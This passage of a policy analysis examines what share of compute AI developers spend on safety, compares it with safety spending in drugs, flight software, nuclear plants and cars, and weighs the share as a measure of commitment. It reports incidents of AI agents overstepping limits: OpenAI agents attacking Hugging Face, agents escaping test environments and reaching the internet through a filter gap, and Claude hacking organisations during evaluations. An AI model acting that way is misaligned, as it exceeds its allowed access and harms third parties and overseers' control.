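Requiring publication could also make the research less useful, because researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's real production code if they would then have to reveal it. The group would therefore exempt some code in advance, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask outside auditors for more exemptions. It also considers an alternative without publication, in which auditors check that the work concerns safety and estimate how much it would benefit the company's models. This alternative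 would rely more on the sampling of compute jobs described earlier.

**A company or country that complies could fall behind its rivals.** A legal minimum for every American developer would keep compliance from putting any of them at a disadvantage to the others, but they could still lose ground to China. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would still need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. The United States could also speed up again if China came close. Since American companies cannot yet protect their models from foreign governments, faster progress might simply give China better models to steal.

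All of these estimates are guesses, and a difference of a few months could determine whether China catches up. Gan's model represents a rival by limiting delays to 12 months, but doesn't include how the rival would respond. In the model, cutting capabilities research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would delay the end of the takeoff period by about 15 months, which would let China catch up. If safety research had the spillover that the AI Futures Project assumes, the delay would be about 10 months, and China would not catch up.

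The need for safety work changes as AI develops. The AI Futures Project itself considers a constant percentage second best. It gains time mostly while models are still fairly weak, but the group would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and stronger AI can help with safety research. Gan's results instead favour doing most safety research, and making most cuts to capabilities research, early.

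Much of this disagreement is about whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve. In the main case, Gan assumes that it doesn't. Productivity would have to rise more than threefold over the takeoff period for the best schedule to increase safety's compute relative to customers', and even that might not be enough. The advice to spend early is therefore less convincing to anyone who expects AI to transform alignment research.

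One alternative is to limit risk directly. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred system, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would require that risk to stay below a ceiling, such as 1 percent a month. A company would then have a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model or choose a safer design, neither of which counts toward a compute share.

But the ceiling would depend on assessors' opinions. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. A ceiling on near-term risk might also give companies too little reason to fund research that takes years to pay off. A minimum share would be harder to misuse, because the same percentage applies to everyone, and would better support long-term research, so the two rules could work together.

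The members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to begin an aggressive slowdown now, but they all support trying a moderate one. They would start by requiring developers to devote a minimum of 5 to 20 percent of their compute to safety, mainly to work out the rules on publication. The lower end would require little change from Anthropic, which probably already uses around 4 percent of its compute for safety research.

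## What do other safety-critical industries spend on safety?

Drug companies spend about 62 percent of their research and development budgets on clinical trials, and a NASA researcher estimates that verification accounts for 75 percent of the cost of developing flight software. Both figures cover all testing, including tests of whether the product works. Figures that better isolate safety spending are much lower. The early trials that mainly test safety account for about 9 percent of drug research spending, and equipment linked to federal safety standards accounts for about 9 percent of the price of an American car.

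### Drugs

PhRMA, a trade association of large drug companies in the United States, asked its members how they divided $102.3 billion of research and development spending in 2021 (PhRMA, 2022).

| Stage | Share of spending | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 14.7% | Is the compound promising and safe enough to try in people? |
| Phase I | 9.0% | Is it safe in a small group, and at what dose? |
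| Phase II | 11.5% | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? |
| Phase III | 28.7% | Does it work in a large group, and do rarer side effects appear? |
| Approval | 4.9% | Does the regulator accept the evidence? |
| Phase IV | 12.9% | What can researchers learn once the drug is on sale? |
| Uncategorized | 18.2% | – |

PhRMA doesn't separate tests of safety from tests of efficacy (whether a drug works), and for most trials that would be hard. In a phase III trial, the same doctors examine the same patients for signs of recovery and side effects.

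The share spent on safety therefore depends on how one counts work that serves both safety and other purposes. If that work is excluded, as in Anthropic's compute figures, only phase I would clearly qualify, at 9 percent. Adding half the cost of phases II to IV would raise the share to 36 percent, and counting every trial in full would raise it to 62 percent. Animal toxicity tests would add to all three figures, but PhRMA doesn't separate them from other preclinical work.

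The 12.9 percent for phase IV probably overstates spending on safety monitoring after approval, because it includes all research on drugs already on the market, such as trials of new uses. But it may leave out the routine handling of side-effect reports, if companies record that work outside their research budgets.

These companies spent 21.2 percent of their sales on research and development in 2021. Phase I trials cost 1.9 percent of sales, and all trials together cost about 13 percent.

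### Flight software

The 75 percent figure comes from *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, an undated NASA Ames Research Center paper by Brat. The figure covers verification and validation, or checking that software meets its requirements and does what its users need. Brat also writes that software and systems make up more than half the cost of developing a new airliner. He gives no source for either number.

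If software accounted for that entire half, verifying it would take about 38 percent of the airliner's development cost. But "systems" presumably includes hardware, and if software is only half of the systems cost, the figure drops to 19 percent.

Aviation authorities evaluate flight software under a standard called DO-178C, which has five levels based on how serious a failure would be. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a verification tool, reports that certifying a complex system at the highest level costs more than $25 million and typically takes five years or more. Programmers working at that level produce 3 to 12 lines of code a day, at about $100 a line. If an engineer costs $1,000 a day, each line would cost $83 to $333, so the $100 figure fits only the faster teams. These amounts don't show what share of development spending goes to certification. For an airliner that costs $10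 billion to develop, $25 million is 0.25 percent, but an airliner contains many systems that need approval.

Part of the cost of verification comes from finding mistakes late. Brat writes that 80 to 90 percent of faults arise before testing starts, but engineers find 96 percent of them during testing, when a fix may require a new design. Airbus has replaced some of its testing with mathematical proofs that the code meets its requirements. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Airbus has published no financial estimate, but that such methods typically save 30 to 50 percent, according to industry surveys. If a company spent 75 percent of its software budget on verification and then halved that cost, verification's share would fall to 60 percent, even though the software would be no less safe.

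### Nuclear plants

No reliable figure seems to exist for the share of a nuclear plant's cost that is due to safety requirements. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), a peer-reviewed study, comes closest to providing one, but its best-known number is easy to misread.

The study examined the containment building, an airtight steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its construction cost in the United States more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30 percent of the increase came from safety inspections and quality checks that interfered with work on site. If the cost exactly doubled, this interference made up 15 percent of the building's final cost. The building was only 3 to 4 percent of the plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the interference would come to about 0.6 percent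 of the plant's cost.

That is far too low for safety as a whole, since nearly the entire building is arguably a safety feature. A newer design relies on natural air flow for cooling, so operators have less to do in an emergency. It needed a steel shell five times as thick, which was the largest single cause of the cost increase after 1987. Eash-Gates and colleagues counted this as research and development rather than as a safety cost, because the designers also wanted a simpler building that was easier to construct.

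Analysts disagree about how much of the rise in nuclear plant costs to blame on regulation. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, accounted for 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. IFP writes that most observers blame growing regulation for the extra labour. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* also says that changing rules forced builders to redo work, but that the effect of regulation is hard to separate from the effects of management problems and design decisions.

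The construction data partly support both views. Productivity on nuclear sites fell sharply after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when regulators demanded more documentation and stationed inspectors at the sites. But workers at six plants attributed 27 percent of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which had little to do with safety rules.

### Cars

The best official figures on safety spending are for cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) pays engineers to take vehicles apart, estimate what each safety feature costs to make, and add a markup for overheads and dealers. *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) combines these studies for 2019 model-year vehicles.

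Technologies linked to federal safety standards added $2,428 to the average passenger car, or 9.2 percent of its price of $26,385. They added $2,269 to the average light truck or van, which was a smaller share of the price (5.9 percent) because these vehicles cost much more. About a third of the added cost for cars came from equipment that manufacturers had adopted voluntarily.

The true share is higher, because Simons left out equipment that every vehicle had by 1965, such as basic brakes, and newer features that no standard covered, such as automatic braking. The cost can also fall while the equipment stays the same. Between 1999 and 2003, the average cost per car, adjusted for inflation, fell from $1,638 to $1,596, although the weight of the equipment barely changed. Simons assumes that parts become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience.

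NHTSA calculated that the standards cost consumers $38 billion in 2019 and produced $881 billion in benefits, including lives saved and injuries avoided, according to *Sacrificing safety is not the way to make cars affordable* from IIHS, a research body funded by American insurers. Nobody could do the same calculation for the risk of losing control of advanced AI, because there is no comparable accident record.

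### Why these industries spend so much

A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence. Congress introduced this system in response to disasters. In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, it also required proof that new drugs worked. Some of the nuclear rules also followed an accident, a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

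*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely cut corners on safety, because they would face rejection by regulators, expensive lawsuits and customers who prefer proven medicines. All three pressures are much weaker for AI developers. An AI developer can usually still release its model after cancelling a safety research project, but a drug company can't sell a new drug without trials. Liability matters less for nuclear power because American law caps what plant operators must pay after an accident.

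Safety spending in these industries is hard to isolate when safety is part of the design, as AI developers say it is in their own work. A stronger car door protects passengers, but a car needs doors anyway. NHTSA therefore chooses a baseline, usually the last model year before it proposed a rule, and attributes only the cost of later changes to that rule. This let it estimate the cost of even padding and changes to a car's structure.

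An AI developer could similarly estimate the cost of a safeguard by comparing the cost of serving a model with and without it. The method would not work for alignment research, because there is no earlier version of a finished product to use for comparison.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

People who compare AI with these industries mostly discuss rules rather than budgets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, drugs and finance. Some proposals would require developers to show that certain risks are below a set threshold, and others would adapt systems for reporting accidents. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on liability rules from several industries to propose safety documentation for frontier AI.

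*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring AI developers to get approval for their models, cites the $4.6 billion for medical product safety in the FDA's 2024 budget. It argues that an AI regulator would need far less because the FDA oversees about 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities. The figure suits that argument, but it is the regulator's budget, not what companies spend. PhRMA's members spent about 14 times as much on trials in 2021.

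It would be just as misleading to compare the 62 percent for all drug trials with the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic used for safety work. Phase III trials mainly test whether a drug works, and the closest equivalent in AI is testing a model's capabilities, which doesn't count as safety work. The 9 percent for phase I is a fairer comparison and makes the gap much smaller, but it is a share of spending rather than compute. The earlier middle estimate of Anthropic's safety spending, 4 percent of its research, development and administration costs, is a little under half the drug companies' 9 percent.

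| Figure | Share | Measured against | Date | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drug trials | 62% | Research and development spending | 2021 | All tests of models, including capability tests |
| Phase I drug trials | 9% | Research and development spending | 2021 | Safety tests before release |
| Verification of flight software | 75% | Software development cost | Undated | All checks for errors in code and models |
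| Safety interference in nuclear construction | About 30% | Increase in the cost of the containment building | 1976–2017 | Delays caused by safety reviews |
| Equipment linked to car safety standards | 9.2% | Average price of a car | 2019 | Filters and monitors on a released model |

None of these equivalents includes alignment research, which makes up part of Anthropic's 6 percent. Drug and aircraft companies spend most of this money on established tests, while AI safety researchers still have to invent many of theirs.

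Two features of these industries would work well for AI. Companies must produce evidence that a product is safe before they can sell it, and someone independent checks that evidence. For flight software, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), accredited evaluators check the manufacturer's evidence at four stages of development, and aviation authorities oversee the evaluators. A government could set up a similar system for AI without choosing a minimum share of resources for safety, since developers would have to spend whatever it took to produce the evidence. *Certified Safe* suggests that industry fees could help pay for the system, as they do at the FDA.

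Nuclear, aviation and car companies also use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular design is safe. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) found little work that applied safety cases to AI in such industries, and the examples it cites involve only hypothetical systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that many of these industries' tools, such as audits and backup defences, could apply to AI but can be difficult to adapt.

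One reason is that aircraft engineers know much more about how their products fail than AI developers do. They write the requirements for flight software and can trace each part of the code back to them, while a neural network's behaviour comes from numbers it learned in training. Brat's team used an error-checking program on the code of an experimental F-15 flight controller that contained a small neural network. The program could not rule out an error in 20 of 292 places, which Brat attributes to the network's unusual structure. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the code handled memory correctly, because the program could not check whether the network had learned to fly the aircraft safely.

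AI models also change much faster than drugs or aircraft. An approved drug remains the same molecule for decades, so its trials stay relevant. Aviation authorities used the previous version of their software standard for 19 years before DO-178C replaced it in 2011. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a five-year certification process would finish long after a model was obsolete. Developers may therefore need to spend a larger share on testing than drug companies do to get equally good evidence, unless much of that evidence carries over from one model to the next.

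## Is the share a good measure of a developer's commitment?

The safety share is a fair measure of how a developer ranks safety against its other aims, as long as the definition of safety work and the total it is measured against stay the same. It is a poor measure of how safe the developer's models are, and it leaves out some of the largest sacrifices a company can make for safety, such as delaying the training or release of a model.

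A company can praise safety without spending anything, but the chips it uses for safety experiments can't also serve customers or train its next model. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. Moving $100 million of compute from serving customers to safety research could therefore cost it more than $200 million in sales, if customers would have used all of that compute.

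A high share is also hard to fake for long. The hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 staff could raise its narrow share from 7 to 15 percent by relabelling its human-feedback team. To report another rise the next year, it would have to move staff into safety work or relabel work that plainly isn't safety work.

The share also allows comparisons over time. Safety headcount rises at almost any company that grows fortyfold, so headcount alone makes fast-growing companies look more committed every year.

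### Amounts and results

One objection is that an alignment experiment needs the same number of chips whoever runs it, so a small share of a large company's resources can support more research than a large share of a small company's. This objection is strongest for research that others can use. Amodei hopes that other companies will adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and their benefit would depend on how much research Anthropic did, not on the share of its resources that the research took.

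The total amount of resources a developer devotes to safety is a weaker sign of commitment than the share, because it makes the richest company look the most dedicated. Larger companies also need more safety work, because they have more models and agents to test and monitor.

A small, good team may also reduce more risk than a large one, and extra safety work doesn't guarantee results. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* how it was strengthening its research environments, monitoring and alignment research. On 20 September, another agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web reached the public internet through a gap in the network filter, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. It sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot,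 Exame reported in *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026).

But results are hard to judge when failures are rare. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Suppose that each case came from a single run and that nothing has improved since. The chance of finding no such case in another 141,000 runs would be:

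e^(−3) ≈ 5%

In a review a third as large, the chance would be e^(−1), or about 37 percent, so a careless company can have a clean record for some time. But its managers choose how much to spend on safety, and outsiders could check that spending before anything goes wrong.

### The power to stop a release

A staff count does not show how much influence safety researchers have. Ten people who can stop a release may do more for safety than 100 who only write papers. For example, KTVU reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. It is unclear whether the researchers could have stopped the release themselves or had to persuade executives.

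A company can also put this authority in a written rule. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability, and the company's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity and so required stronger safeguards. Such a rule depends on the company measuring its models honestly and not rewriting the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

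A safety team needs resources as well as authority. A team with a veto but too little compute can't test a model properly, so it will rarely have the evidence to justify using the veto. Outsiders also learn little from an unused veto, because the models may have been safe or the team may have been afraid to object.

### Relabelling and spillover

If investors or regulators reward a high share, companies will have reason to stretch the definition of safety work. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) has a similar worry about risk reports, which he thinks any developer could game. He says Anthropic, in addition to its own safety policy, has already written a framework to satisfy California's law.

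Switching to another measure would not remove this incentive. A company could describe a late delivery of chips as a safety delay, or report only failures that were easy to fix. If the measure is the share of compute used for safety work, an auditor can at least sample computing jobs and check whether they are labeled correctly.

Capability spillover raises a different problem, because safety work could speed up the development it is meant to make safe. Suppose that safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as the same compute spent on them directly, as Gan assumes in some versions of the model. The effect of raising the safety share by five percentage points then depends on where the compute comes from:

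| Source of the five points | Direct change in capabilities compute | Spillover | Net effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| Customers | 0 | +1 | +1 |

A higher safety share slows capabilities research in the first row and speeds it up slightly in the second. Companies that publish a safety share should therefore also publish the shares that go to capabilities research and to customers.

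### Delay as a cost

A company can postpone a model by six weeks without changing its safety share if it uses its staff and chips for other capabilities work in the meantime. The share can even rise without any extra safety work, because the postponed training run no longer adds to the total resources used.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided it needed better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

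Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, or 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead.

Investor pressure helps explain why Anthropic waits only 14 days before using new models for capabilities research, even though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90, according to Global News. Competition is probably another reason, because a voluntary wait slows only Anthropic, while a legally required one would also slow its American rivals.

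An earlier delay lasted longer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei estimated that the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He included it in a list of nine commercially costly decisions, in reply to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI.

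OpenAI has accepted delays too. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that it paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. After the September escape, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and said it would not resume training that model. It also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and done more security testing. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI later said this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

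These pauses are weaker evidence of commitment than a delay that no incident prompted, which is how Amodei described Anthropic's six-week delay. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits and government action if it carries on, so it might stop even if it cared only about money. Sydney von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale, told Exame that the big question was whether OpenAI would fix the root cause or make a superficial fix and resume training as fast as possible.

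### The sceptics' reading

A programmer who writes the newsletter Tech Trenches argues in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when it is ready. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished pre-training some models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would expose such a public deception.

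Some evidence suggests that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Even the programmer accepts that something changed. But the filing doesn't prove that safety was the only reason for the delay.

He also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. These releases are weak evidence against the delay, because a model that starts training in January instead of November would not have been on sale by then. Global News reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal use of one.

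Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. The rise does not necessarily mean that the company suffered little. Tech Trenches notes that the shares were joining MSCI's global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy them. Investors had also known about a delay since October.

The argument about regulation is stronger. Amodei wants a law that requires government testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods at companies on or near the frontier. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share offering and can easily afford this, while a smaller company trying to catch up might not be able to. A draft bill leaked in October, which Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, would have overridden some state safety rules. Amodei's November essay instead calls for a federal law that mainly sets a minimum states can exceed.

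OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to slow down. Siddiqui reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because it was so short of compute. Around the same time, Sam Altman discussed with OpenAI staff whether to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. A pause in training could relieve such a shortage by freeing chips to serve customers, although there is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason.

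A delay can serve both safety and profit, so a commercial benefit doesn't prove that the safety reason is false. It does make the delay weaker evidence of commitment. Extending a delay while a rival released a stronger model would be better evidence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its choice forced by circumstances.

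### Five measures together

Five measures would give a better picture than the share alone:

- The safety share, for the priority a company gives to safety.
- The absolute amount, for the research its safety staff can do.
- Decision rights, meaning who can stop a training run or release and who can overrule them.
- Delays accepted, with the original date, the reason and the condition for ending each one.
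- Results on known failures, tested in the same way each time.

The table applies them in outline to the two developers with the most public evidence.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety share | About 6 percent of research compute in one week of July 2026 | Not published |
| Absolute amount | Estimated $210 million to $870 million in the first half of 2026 | About 200 staff, compute not published |
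| Decision rights | The company sets the standard for starting the delayed training | Researchers raised concerns before the company halted GPT-6.1 Astra, but their formal powers are unclear |
| Delays accepted | Mythos for about four months, the next model for at least six weeks, and a 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research | Training pauses in August and September, GPT-6.1 Astra shelved |
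| Results on known failures | Disclosed in July that Claude had hacked three organisations, and has since fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues | An agent reached the internet in September, after the July attack on Hugging Face |

Anthropic's record is easier to assess, mainly because it has published a compute figure. OpenAI's share could be higher or lower than Anthropic's. It is also unclear which company's delays cost more. OpenAI could have started earning money from GPT-6.1 Astra almost immediately, while Anthropic's next model was still months from release when the company postponed its training.

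The results don't clearly favour either company. OpenAI failed to prevent a second escape, but it found the problem within days and published an account of it. Anthropic's 18,000 fixes took a lot of work, but they count as a result only if break-ins become rarer. It would help to show whether break-ins have become rarer if Anthropic repeated its review of evaluation runs with the same method.

Decision rights are the hardest of the five for outsiders to judge at either company. Embedded evaluators could find out who has overruled whom, but thezvi writes that the laboratories promised them full employee-like access and have not provided it. Anthropic could make its own delay easier to judge by publishing the standard its next model has to meet before training starts, and letting the evaluators confirm that the standard has been met.
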